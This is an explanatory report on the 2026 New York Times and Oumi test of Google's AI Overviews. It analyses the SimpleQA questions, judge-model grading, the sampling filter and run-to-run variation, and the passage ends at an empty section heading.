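# How The New York Times and Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews in 2026

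## What was tested, by whom, and what was reported

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary, with links to web pages, that Google shows at the top of some search results. In April 2026 *The New York Times* published a test of these summaries that the AI startup Oumi ran at its request. Oumi put thousands of factual questions to Google Search and graded the overviews on whether they answered correctly and whether the pages they cited supported the answer. It ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, a news report on the Times article. The share of those correct answers that the cited pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

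AI Overviews began in May 2023 as Search Generative Experience, an opt-in experiment, and Google launched it under its present name in the United States in May 2024, according to Rijo's *Explaining AI Overviews* (2026). By June 2026 it had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to a Google figure reported in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Users cannot turn it off, but after searching they can pick a filter that shows only web links. Google explains this on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, where it also warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to click the links and check anything important. That advice is useful only if the linked pages contain the information in the overview, which is why the test's second question matters to ordinary users.

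### How Google produces an overview

Google shows an overview only when its systems determine that a summary would add something to the ordinary results. *AI features and your website*, Google's guide for site owners, says that overviews "often don't trigger". A test that makes 4,326 searches will therefore produce fewer overviews than that to grade.

When Google produces an overview, the ranking systems behind ordinary search fetch relevant, up-to-date pages from its index, and a model then writes a response from the information in them. Google calls this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The model also generates a set of related queries and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra queries might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent weeds from growing.

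The model that writes AI Overviews is a version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, customised for Search. It works alongside the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says the accompanying links are meant to lead to web content that supports the information presented.

An AI Overview can cite pages outside the ten or so results listed below it. Google says in its guide for site owners that its models keep identifying supporting pages while they generate the response, so the links can cover a wider range of pages than a classic search would. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an academic audit, found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear among the first-page results.

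Nobody outside Google can see exactly which text Gemini receives before it writes an AI Overview. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account of the test, describes this as Oumi's biggest methodological problem. Oumi assumed that Gemini received the cited passages along with the title and address of each page. Gemini may also have received other parts of those pages, or pages that Google doesn't list for the user.

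### Answering from memory and answering from search results

A language model can answer a question without access to the web. It is trained on a huge amount of text, and its internal settings retain traces of much of what that text contained, which people in the field loosely call the model's memory. This memory is often right about well-known facts but less reliable on obscure ones, and it contains nothing later than the training data. When a model is connected to a search engine, the system also places retrieved text in the model's input, and the model can take the answer from there.

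Google has relied on this difference since it first had to defend the feature. Within days of the 2024 launch, people were sharing screenshots of strange overviews, most famously one that suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google replied in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that the summaries were "not simply generating an output based on training data" and that it had built them to show only information that top web results back up. Google said the errors usually came from misreading a query, misreading a nuance on a web page, or a shortage of good pages on the subject.

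In Google's own testing, Gemini 3 gave wrong information 28% of the time when it worked without Search, a figure that TechSpot repeats from the Times article. Landymore reports in *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale* that Google said overviews are more accurate than that because they draw on search results before answering. That is plausible, and Oumi's 91% accuracy figure is consistent with it, but the two figures come from different tests, so comparing them gives at best a rough measure of how much searching improves accuracy.

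Even when Google retrieves pages, a sentence in an overview can come from a cited page, from the model's training, or from a misreading of an accurate page. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test query about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google found the right website, which lists Ma as a member, but wrote in the overview that there was no record of his induction.

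### The two questions

Webb writes that the test was meant to find out how accurate AI Overviews are and how often they contain hallucinations. He uses "hallucination" for any claim in a model's output that the text in its input does not support, whereas in everyday talk about AI the word means something false that a model made up. A true statement can be a hallucination in Webb's sense if the pages cited for it don't contain it.

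Correctness concerns only the answer to the user's question, while support concerns every claim in the overview, including background the user never requested. A correct overview counts as ungrounded if the cited passages fail to back even one of its claims. That claim may be a side remark, so the sources for an ungrounded overview may still back its answer to the question.

In one of the errors that the Times picked out, Google was asked about the baseball pitcher Dick Drago and gave his correct age at death but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, the overview answered it correctly but still contained a factual error elsewhere in its text.

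TechSpot lists several other mismatches between answers and sources from the Times's findings: a wrong overview directly followed by a link to a page with the correct information, an accurate overview that cites a page with inaccurate information, and links to irrelevant pages. Webb calls an overview "trustworthy" only when it is both correct and fully supported.

### Benchmarks and judge models

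To score thousands of answers, Oumi needed questions whose answers it already knew, so it used SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring, which lets people compare different systems or versions of the same system. Each SimpleQA question has a single reference answer, which the benchmark treats as true. One query in the test asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google's overview gave 1987, but the correct year is 1986, according to Search Engine Land, citing the Times.

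A person can grade that example by eye in a few seconds, but grading thousands this way is impractical. Simple text matching is unreliable because an overview is written in prose and may mention several years but present only one as the answer. Oumi therefore used judge models, which are AI models that grade the output of another AI system.

Oumi used two AI models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with the reference answer to decide whether it was correct. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, compared each sentence of the overview with the cited passages to decide whether they supported it. This second check needs no reference answer, so it could be done even for a question that nobody knows the answer to. People at Oumi then checked a small sample of both models' verdicts by hand.

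The Decoder pointed out in its coverage that a judge model can also be wrong, but acknowledged that there is no other practical way to check thousands of responses.

### Oumi and its interest in the result

Oumi stands for Open Universal Machine Intelligence, according to VentureBeat. The company announced its launch from Seattle in January 2025, with $10 million in seed funding and a free, open-source platform where developers can train, adapt and evaluate AI models. Its chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, had been a senior engineering manager at Google Cloud AI, and his co-founder Oussama Elachqar had been a machine learning engineer at Apple, according to the launch announcement by Oumi (2025). Oumi is a public benefit corporation, which SiliconANGLE (2025) defines as a for-profit company that must legally balance its financial goals against a stated social or environmental mission.

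The Times came to Oumi because of HallOumi, a model the company released in April 2025. According to Webb, the newspaper came across the model and saw that it could be used to investigate AI Overviews. Users give HallOumi one or more documents and a piece of text, such as a chatbot's answer. For each claim in the text, HallOumi rates how far the documents support the claim and gives a confidence score, the relevant sentences and a written explanation (Oumi, 2025). The explanation is meant to let a person check a flagged claim without reading the whole document. For the test, Oumi used HallOumi++, a later version that it had not released to the public when Webb wrote. Besides "supported" and "unsupported", this version has labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge".

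Oumi also sells a platform that builds custom AI models for businesses, which it launched on 31 March 2026, a week before the Times article. According to SiliconANGLE's *Oumi aims to simplify and automate custom AI model development* (2026), a customer describes a task in ordinary language, and the platform generates training data, trains a model, evaluates it and repeats the process. Customers pay according to use.

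Webb's account of the test, published two weeks after that launch, is partly an advertisement for the platform. Between findings, Webb tells readers that they can use Oumi's technology to build their own models like HallOumi, and that new users get free credits and can sign up without a credit card. The closing summary promotes the platform again.

Oumi makes a detector of unsupported claims, so finding a high rate of them in one of Google's most visible products is good publicity for the company. This matters more for the verdicts on support than for those on correctness. The verdicts on correctness came from GPT-5, which is not Oumi's product, and anyone with the overview and the reference answer can check them. The verdicts on support came from an unreleased Oumi model, so outsiders could not simply rerun the check. According to Webb, however, the newspaper chose the subject and approached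 Oumi. Webb also acknowledges several weaknesses of the method that a pure sales document would have left out. His account gives much more technical detail than the news coverage, so anyone who wants to judge the test has to use it, even though it is partly advertising.

### The two rounds and the published figures

The first round took place in October 2025, when a Gemini 2 model generated the overviews. On 27 January 2026 Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews worldwide, as PPC Land (2026) reported that day. Oumi ran the second round in February. The Times published *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* on 7 April 2026, and the technology site Ars Technica covered the story the same day, according to Digital Today. Webb's account appeared on 14 April.

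Google has changed models again since then. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Google was using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest AI Overview questions. The figures below therefore describe the feature only as it stood in two months.

| As reported in April 2026 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini version behind the overviews | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
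| Google searches | 4,326 | 4,326 |
| Answers correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that were ungrounded | 37% | 56% |

The number of searches covers every SimpleQA question once per round. The percentages are based on considerably fewer overviews; Webb gives 1,609 for Gemini 3. The table's last row gives 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, as do Search Engine Land and The Decoder, but TechSpot reports them as shares of all searches.

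Google rejected the analysis. Its spokesman Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". According to The Decoder, he objected to the use of SimpleQA's questions because the benchmark contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for on Google.

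## Choosing the questions: what SimpleQA measures

Oumi took both the questions and the reference answers from SimpleQA. This saved a great deal of work, but it also made OpenAI's choices about what to ask, and its mistakes in the answers, part of a test of Google Search.

### How OpenAI made the set

OpenAI wanted a quick way to measure whether language models answer short factual questions correctly and whether they recognise what they don't know. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how people the company calls "AI trainers" produced the SimpleQA question set.

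A trainer wrote a question, gave the answer and linked to a web page that supported it. The question had to have a single indisputable answer. Trainers could not ask just where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time. Trainers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, because a new season could change the answer, but they could ask who her partner was in Season 13. Every question had to be answerable as of the end of 2023.

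The questions also had to be hard. After writing a question, the trainer looked at answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in some slightly easier questions.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI dropped a question if the two answers differed, or if the second trainer thought it had several possible answers or an answer that might change. It also dropped questions for which the two trainers had found only one website between them. OpenAI used ChatGPT for some routine work, such as flagging questions that broke the rules and checking whether two answers matched.

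The questions resemble those in a very hard pub quiz. One is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Another asks for the exact date the American record industry's trade body certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* gold (23 October 2018). A third asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira). Dates make up 32.8% of the answers, people 24.1%, numbers 15.3% and places 9.9%. The most common topics are science and technology, politics, and art.

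The questions were difficult for models in 2024. GPT-4o got 38.2% of them right, and OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model that Wei and colleagues tested, got 42.7%. Those models answered from memory. The task is quite different with a search engine, because Wikipedia was among the trainers' sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Often the system only has to find the right article and read the right line in it.

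Google's overviews sometimes gave a wrong answer even when the search had found the right source. One question asked about a river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to The Decoder, the search turned up the correct tourism site, but the overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

### How many of the reference answers are wrong

One of Google's two objections was that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. In a longer version of the company's statement, quoted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), a spokesperson calls SimpleQA "an old benchmark that is known for being full of errors". OpenAI itself estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

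OpenAI reached that estimate by having a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong, and Wei and colleagues then checked all 56 by hand. They found that 15 were correct, seven were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for a month and year, and six contradicted the source the trainer had cited. In the other 28 cases, or 2.8% of the 1,000 questions, something was wrong with the question or its reference answer.

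Some of the 28 questions were ambiguous. One asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A few had more than one right answer, such as a question asking what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, where it appeared in both 2014 and 2015.

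With a sample of 1,000, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 4%. A bigger uncertainty is that this check could find a fault only when the third trainer disagreed with the reference answer. If a popular web page has a date wrong, three people can copy it and nobody will notice. Wei and colleagues also had to assume that the automatic grader never passed a wrong answer as correct. For both reasons, 3% is more likely to be too low than too high.

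A fault rate of 3% hardly makes the questions "full of errors", but it is large enough to matter in this test. A faulty question can cause a correct overview to be marked wrong, and Oumi marked only 9% of the February overviews wrong.

### Google's cleaned-up version

Google's researchers had examined SimpleQA in detail before Oumi ran its test. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a filtered and corrected set of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's 4,326. Google's spokesman said the company uses a similar approach in its internal evaluations, according to Digital Today's *Google AI Overviews wrong 1 in 10 answers*.

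Haas and colleagues found wrong reference answers and a great deal of repetition in SimpleQA. It has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which is 2.7% of the set. Another eight are about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven are about which episode of *South Park* something happens in. They suspect that the trainers had the wrong incentives, which is plausible because a trainer who found one subject that GPT-4 got wrong could keep going back to it.

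Repetition gives some very narrow subjects a lot of weight, though it does not make any of the answers wrong. If Google had poor pages on the history of Colombian towns, that alone could lower its score on the full set by up to 2.7 percentage points.

Haas and colleagues cut the set down in this order:

| Reason for removing questions | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
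| Nearly the same meaning as another question | 224 | 2,871 |
| Nearly the same wording as another question | 207 | 2,664 |
| Source site restricts use of its content by AI developers | 809 | 1,855 |
| Too many questions on one topic or with one type of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous, or sources conflict (answers other than numbers) | 101 | 1,117 |
| Sources conflict (numerical answers) | 44 | 1,073 |
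| All the leading models answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

Only 145 of the 3,326 removed questions were cut for ambiguity or conflicting sources. Half of the 3,326 were cut because they resembled other questions or shared a source with them. The drop from 4,326 questions to 1,000 therefore doesn't show that three quarters of SimpleQA is unsound.

On the other hand, those 145 were about 12% of the 1,218 questions left after the earlier steps, well above OpenAI's 3%. Part of the gap comes from how Haas and colleagues chose which questions to keep. When several overlapped, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This would have favored questions with wrong reference answers as well as hard ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. So 12% is probably too high for the original set. The real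 figure may lie between the two, but neither study establishes it.

SimpleQA Verified also loosened the reference answers for many numerical questions. SimpleQA gives the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,578, and the original grading instructions would mark 2,111,532 wrong. SimpleQA Verified accepts any number between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157.

### Whether the cleaner set would have changed the result

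Oumi replied to Google that the choice between the two sets makes little difference. Webb writes that, according to public leaderboards, a Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified differ by no more than about 3%. He then leaves readers to decide whether it is valid to criticize Oumi for not testing Google's product on Google's own dataset. His point about independence is fair, but OpenAI, which made the set Oumi used, competes with Google.

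Google's own numbers support the claim about scores. Haas and colleagues ran 13 models on both sets and compared their F1-scores, which combine the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified, 0.5 points higher than on the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.4 points lower on the new set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.4 points lower. Scores for some other companies' models changed more, with Claude Sonnet 4 falling by 4.4 points and o4-mini rising by 2.9.

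Gemini 3 Pro fits as well. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) puts its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified at 72.1%. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a third-party table of scores from February 2026, lists 69.3% for the original set. The 2.8-point difference is presumably the sort of gap Webb had in mind.

However, the scores are close for a reason that weakens Oumi's argument. Haas and colleagues tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1-score as they filtered the questions. It rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when they removed ambiguous and conflicting questions, and to 58.4 when they set acceptable ranges for numerical answers. It fell back to 55.6 when they removed the questions that every leading model could answer. The gain from cleaning the set and the loss from selecting harder questions roughly cancelled out, so the similar totals don't show that the faults in SimpleQA are harmless.

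The corrections and the extra difficulty might not cancel out for AI Overviews. Haas and colleagues selected questions that are hard for models to answer from memory, but many of those are easy for a system that can look up the answers. Such a system would benefit from the corrections and might lose very little from the extra difficulty. A gap of three points would also be a third of the errors for AI Overviews, which miss 9% of the questions, compared with about a tenth for a model that misses 28%.

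Oumi could have checked this without running another search. The 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified come from SimpleQA, so Oumi had already put most or all of them to Google in some form. If they were as likely as the other questions to produce an overview that Oumi could grade, about 370 of the 1,609 graded overviews from February would be answers to SimpleQA Verified questions. Regrading those against the corrected answers would have addressed Google's objection directly, but Webb reports no separate result for them.

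### What the same questions show when a system can search

The 91% for AI Overviews is hard to judge without knowing how other systems do on these questions. Haas and colleagues intended SimpleQA Verified for models working without tools, and The Decoder notes that SimpleQA was also meant to be used without internet access. Most published scores therefore measure how well models answer from memory.

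Google's 28% error rate for Gemini 3 without Search probably comes from SimpleQA Verified, although none of the coverage identifies the test. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google's launch post for the model, lists a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, which leaves 27.9% of the questions without a correct answer.

If so, "28% wrong" is slightly imprecise, because a model also fails to score when it declines to answer. This hardly matters for Gemini but can matter a great deal for other models. Until August 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran SimpleQA Verified without telling models to guess. Its page on the benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions under those conditions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%.

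Google's 28% figure describes Gemini 3 without web access, on questions chosen to be hard for a model to answer from memory. Nobody who uses Google Search gets answers that way, so Landymore seems wrong to call the figure "no less damning" than Oumi's result.

Search greatly improves SimpleQA scores. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (March 2025) reported 90% for GPT-4o search preview and 88% for the smaller GPT-4o mini search preview, both connected to the web. Without search, Wei and colleagues had measured 38.2% for GPT-4o and 8.6% for GPT-4o mini. Search therefore narrowed the gap between the large and small models from about 30 points to two.

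| System | Search | Questions | Correct | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | SimpleQA | 8.6% | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | No | SimpleQA | 38.2% | Wei and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | SimpleQA | 69.3% | Wizwand |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | Yes | SimpleQA | 88% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o search preview | Yes | SimpleQA | 90% | OpenAI |
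| AI Overviews, February 2026 | Yes | SimpleQA (1,609 graded) | 91% | Webb |

In February 2026 Google's overviews did about as well as OpenAI's search models had done eleven months earlier. The comparison is rough because OpenAI tested its own products, the graders were different, and Oumi could grade an overview for only about a third of the questions. Google also has to produce overviews for an enormous number of searches, and according to The Decoder it was probably using a Flash version of Gemini 3, which is cheaper and less capable than Gemini 3 Pro. If that is right, the model would have scored below 72% from memory, and search would have contributed more to the 91%.

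Haas and colleagues at Google found that models performed "near perfect" on SimpleQA Verified when they could use tools such as search, so they advise using the set only to test memory. By that standard, the AI Overviews' 91% accuracy, or about one wrong answer in eleven, looks mediocre.

But some of that near-perfect performance comes from how Haas and colleagues built the set. To find conflicting sources, they compared the reference answers with the answers of several search-connected models, and they removed or corrected questions where the conflict was clear. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it also removes questions that search-connected models get wrong, so the remaining ones are bound to suit such models. The original SimpleQA still contains its faulty questions, and even a flawless system would probably score no more than about 97% on it. Haas and colleagues also give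 no exact number for "near perfect". The 91% is still weak next to their result, but the gap is smaller than the nine points between 91% and 100%.

The scores of search-connected systems fall quickly as questions get harder. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Search, a set of 1,884 questions that Google made specifically for these systems. Many of the questions require several steps. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, so a model has to identify the creator, find his films and compare their dates. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching and gave all models the same search engine. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% and GPT-5 scored 77.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 85.6%, according to the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko.

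*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. GPT-5 with tools scored 43.2% on the hardest part of the set. The accuracy of a search-connected system can thus range from below half to nearly perfect, depending on the questions. Oumi's 91% is the accuracy of AI Overviews on SimpleQA, and it probably doesn't hold for everything people type into Google.

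### A ready-made set or a sample of real searches

Google's complaint that SimpleQA does not resemble real searches is harder to answer than its complaint about errors. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the first complaint is "somewhat valid", but that outside tests are crucial because they avoid conflicts of interest.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 24,000 conversations that some 11,650 people held over seven weeks with AI systems that search the web. Simple factual lookups made up 19.3% of the prompts. Most of the others were requests for things like recommendations, explanations or analysis. English accounted for 58.3% of the data, whereas SimpleQA is entirely in English. The participants had come to a website to compare chatbots, so their prompts were probably longer and more ambitious than ordinary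 Google searches, and the 19.3% figure may not hold for Google. Still, it suggests that a test made up only of factual lookups leaves out a lot of what people want from such systems.

Nobody can tell from SimpleQA alone whether the error rate on real searches is higher or lower than the one Oumi found. The Decoder points out that selecting tricky questions naturally raises the failure rate, and a typical search for a fact is surely less obscure than the date on which someone founded a town in Boyacá. But in other ways SimpleQA is easier for a search engine than many real searches. Every question is a clear, complete sentence with one answer that never changes, and the trainers who checked it had at least two websites available. OpenAI's rules excluded vague questions, questions about something that happened that morning, and questions on which good sources disagree, though many real searches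 are of these kinds.

Google's objection that SimpleQA's questions are unlike real searches also applies to SimpleQA Verified, the version it prefers. Haas and colleagues selected from the same trainers' questions and corrected the answers, but did not make the questions any more like real searches. When Google launched Gemini 3, it cited the model's score on SimpleQA Verified as evidence of "great progress on factual accuracy". Google can consistently use the set to measure a model's memory while rejecting it as a measure of Search.

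A benchmark made by someone else still has advantages for a newspaper. OpenAI fixed the questions in 2024, so Oumi could not choose ones that would embarrass Google. Anyone can download the same questions and repeat the searches. There are enough questions to keep chance variation small, provided that most of them yield something to grade, and other systems have already been scored on them. Most importantly, the benchmark includes the answers. To grade a sample of real searches, Oumi would have needed people to research every answer and would have had to decide what to do with the many searches that have no single right answer.

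Publishing a benchmark also has a drawback, because the answers may end up in a model's training data. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with SimpleQA Verified and the Chinese model Qwen3-Max-Instruct. A system that had memorised the answers could look better at searching than it is.

The larger obstacle to using real searches is that only Google has the records. Sap worries most about wrong overviews on health, and says they are hard to study without knowing what people type into the search box. Google's researchers are better placed. For FACTS Parametric, another of their question sets, Cheng and colleagues started with questions in which many users had shown an interest. Some, such as "kevin abstract hometown", look just like searches. The researchers then picked the less popular topics and kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer from memory. The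 remaining questions were hard enough to separate good models from better ones, but they were no longer a fair sample of what people ask.

A test meant to rank models needs hard questions, because it can't separate models that all get everything right. Wei and colleagues therefore passed over Natural Questions, a set based on real Google searches that Google published in 2019, as too easy for today's models. A tester measuring how often AI Overviews mislead people would want to keep the easy questions, as other studies of AI Overviews have done by starting from real or trending searches. Even a few hundred such searches, with answers researched by hand, would have given the Times a figure to compare with the 91%.

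## Collecting the answers: from 4,326 searches to 1,609 graded overviews

With the questions chosen, Oumi had to collect Google's answers. It took them from the ordinary search page, as a user would see it.

### From the search page to text

A program opened a web browser, entered a question from SimpleQA and pressed the button that expands the overview. It took a screenshot and recorded the addresses of the cited pages. Text-recognition software turned the screenshot into plain text. The program then downloaded the cited pages and extracted the passages Google had pointed to. Google resists automated traffic, and Webb lists collecting the answers among the main challenges of the test.

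Reading the text from a screenshot avoids relying on the page's code, which Google keeps changing. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, took the text from the code and had to locate it by searching for the small AI Overview icon. For seven searches, the code contained a notice, hidden from users, that no overview was available. A screenshot leaves out such hidden text, but the software reading it may misread a character. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and one misread digit can turn a correct year into a wrong one. Webb gives no error rate for this step. A tester could estimate one in an afternoon by comparing a hundred screenshots with the extracted text.

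Webb doesn't mention checking whether a program gets the same kind of results as a person, which is also worth checking. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 100 searches by hand on a laptop and through an automated service at the same time. The sources in the hand-run overviews resembled those in the automated ones about as closely as the sources in two automated runs resembled each other.

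When a search produced no overview, or a cited page failed to load, Oumi's program waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. Retrying recovers overviews lost to a bad connection, but it can also change the sample. If Google shows an overview for some question only one time in five, a single search has a 20% chance of finding it, while five searches have a 67% chance. If overviews that appear only occasionally are worse than average, retrying lowers the measured accuracy. The effect is probably small, because when the Washington University researchers repeated a search on another day, an overview was present both times or absent both times in 96% of cases.

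### The filter

Most links in an AI Overview lead to a particular passage. The address includes a few words from the page, and the browser jumps to them. Other links lead to a whole page or a PDF. Oumi graded an overview only if every link pointed to a passage and the program could find all of those passages.

This strict rule makes sense because Oumi wanted to know whether the sources backed every claim, and a tester who is missing one source can't tell whether it contained the support. The Washington University researchers were less strict. They read full pages and PDFs and could check 7,491 of their 7,583 overviews, but they skipped social media pages, which made up 14% of the links. About 60% of the claims they marked as contradicted by the sources or missing from them came from overviews with at least one skipped page, so some of those claims may have been supported after all.

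Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) took a third approach in *Does the Citation Matter?*, a Northwestern University study of health questions. They labelled a statement "indeterminate" when the readable sources did not support it and another source cited for it was unreadable, and they kept the rest of the overview. About 11% of all statements were indeterminate.

After the filter, Oumi had 1,609 overviews from February, 37% of the 4,326 questions. Press reports often gave the larger number as the size of the test. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) refers to "4,326 AI Overviews", and Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, writes that Oumi "ran and evaluated" that many searches. The smaller sample only raises the margin of error on 91% from 0.9 to about 1.4 percentage points either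 way. The bigger concern is that the 2,717 missing questions may differ from the rest.

Webb gives no total for October, but it was probably much smaller than February's. Only 158 questions had an overview that Oumi could assess in both rounds. In February, 37% of all questions had one. If that rate also held for the questions that had an assessable overview in October, there were about 425 of them. There were even fewer if the same questions tend to produce assessable overviews each time, which seems likely. This estimate would be too low if Oumi applied a stricter rule when it matched the two rounds.

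### How the missing questions could change the result

Webb doesn't say how many of the 2,717 questions produced no overview and how many produced one that the filter removed. Grossman and colleagues got overviews for 86% of 1,000 questions that real users had asked Google. At that rate, the SimpleQA questions would have produced about 3,700 overviews, and the filter would have removed more than half of them.

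The questions with no overview were probably harder than average. Google says it shows overviews where it has "high confidence" in their quality, and tries to hold them back when the web has little good information on a subject. If Google had answered every question, its accuracy would probably have been lower. The 91% can still accurately describe the overviews people see, but comparing it with the score of a model that had to attempt all 4,326 questions probably favors Google.

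The overviews that the filter removed are a more serious problem, because users do see those. Suppose there were 2,100 of them. If 85% were correct, the accuracy of all the overviews together would be about 88%. If 95% were correct, it would be about 93%. Overviews that cite PDFs may have more errors than usual because they concern obscure facts found only in old reports, or fewer because they rely on official documents.

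Oumi could have settled this with data it already had. Checking correctness requires only the overview and the reference answer, so GPT-5 could have graded every overview the program collected, regardless of its links. Oumi needed the filter only to check whether the linked pages supported the overview. Webb reports no accuracy figure for the discarded overviews.

The filter probably made Google's overviews look better supported than they are overall. An overview with more links was more likely to fail the filter. If the program can find the linked passage for nine links in ten, an overview with three links has a 73% chance of passing, but one with eight has only a 43% chance. Overviews with many links also tend to be longer, so they contain more claims that could be unsupported. Google may also find it easier to link to a passage when the page says almost exactly what the overview says.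 In that case, the overviews that passed would be better supported than those that didn't.

The graded overviews seem to have had few links. The Decoder reports 5,380 cited sources, which is 3.3 per overview if they all belong to the 1,609. The median in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* was eight. SimpleQA's narrow questions may produce short overviews with few sources. But Grossman and colleagues note that Google displays three sources at first and the rest only after another click. Webb describes expanding the overview's text but doesn't mention expanding the list of sources. If the program recorded only the sources displayed at first, Oumi may have marked some claims as unsupported when the support was in a source it never opened. Oumi could rule this out by publishing the number of links per overview.

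### One search for each question

The same search can produce two different overviews seconds apart, as The Decoder points out. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, describes a response as "one draw from a distribution".

Grossman and colleagues measured this by running each of 100 searches twice at the same time. For each pair, they divided the number of sources that both overviews cited by the number that at least one cited. The average was 0.66, compared with 0.78 for ordinary search results. Switching between a phone and a desktop computer lowered the average to 0.55, while moving the search from New Jersey to Texas made almost no difference. Trivial changes to the wording, such as "what's" for "what is", also altered the sources more than repeating the search unchanged.

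The differences grow with time. When the Washington University researchers got overviews for the same search on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. They used trending searches, though, and the news behind those was changing too. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches after about two months. The overlap in pages was 18% for AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary Google results, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field. The AI answers still covered largely the same range of topics.

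An overview's wording and sources can change while the year it gives remains correct, so this variation probably affects the verdicts on support more than those on correctness. Because overviews vary, a reader who repeats a search the Times described and gets a correct answer has not shown that the newspaper was wrong.

One search per question is enough to estimate average accuracy, because lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out over 1,609 questions. But it can't show whether Google answers the same 91% of questions correctly every time or answers every question correctly 91% of the time. If a user got a wrong answer, searching again would usually correct it in the second case but never in the first. Repeating the searches would show which case is closer to the truth. In the second case, eight searches per question would also cut the average's margin of error from 1.4 points to 0.5.

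Repeats are even more useful for comparing two rounds. If an overview was right in October and wrong in February, the new model may have caused the error, or Google may have been giving both answers all along. *Ask Again* (2026) recommends testing many prompts, each measured before and after the change, because the answers to a single prompt can differ through ordinary variation.

The survey cites a proposal for seven or eight repeats per question, with the caveat that this number comes from a small set of Swiss searches. It recommends repeating searches until the estimate is precise enough for the tester's purpose. Running every SimpleQA question eight times would take 34,608 searches per round. Running a random 200 questions eight times each would take only 1,600 and still give a fair idea of how often the answers change.

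### What Gemini was given

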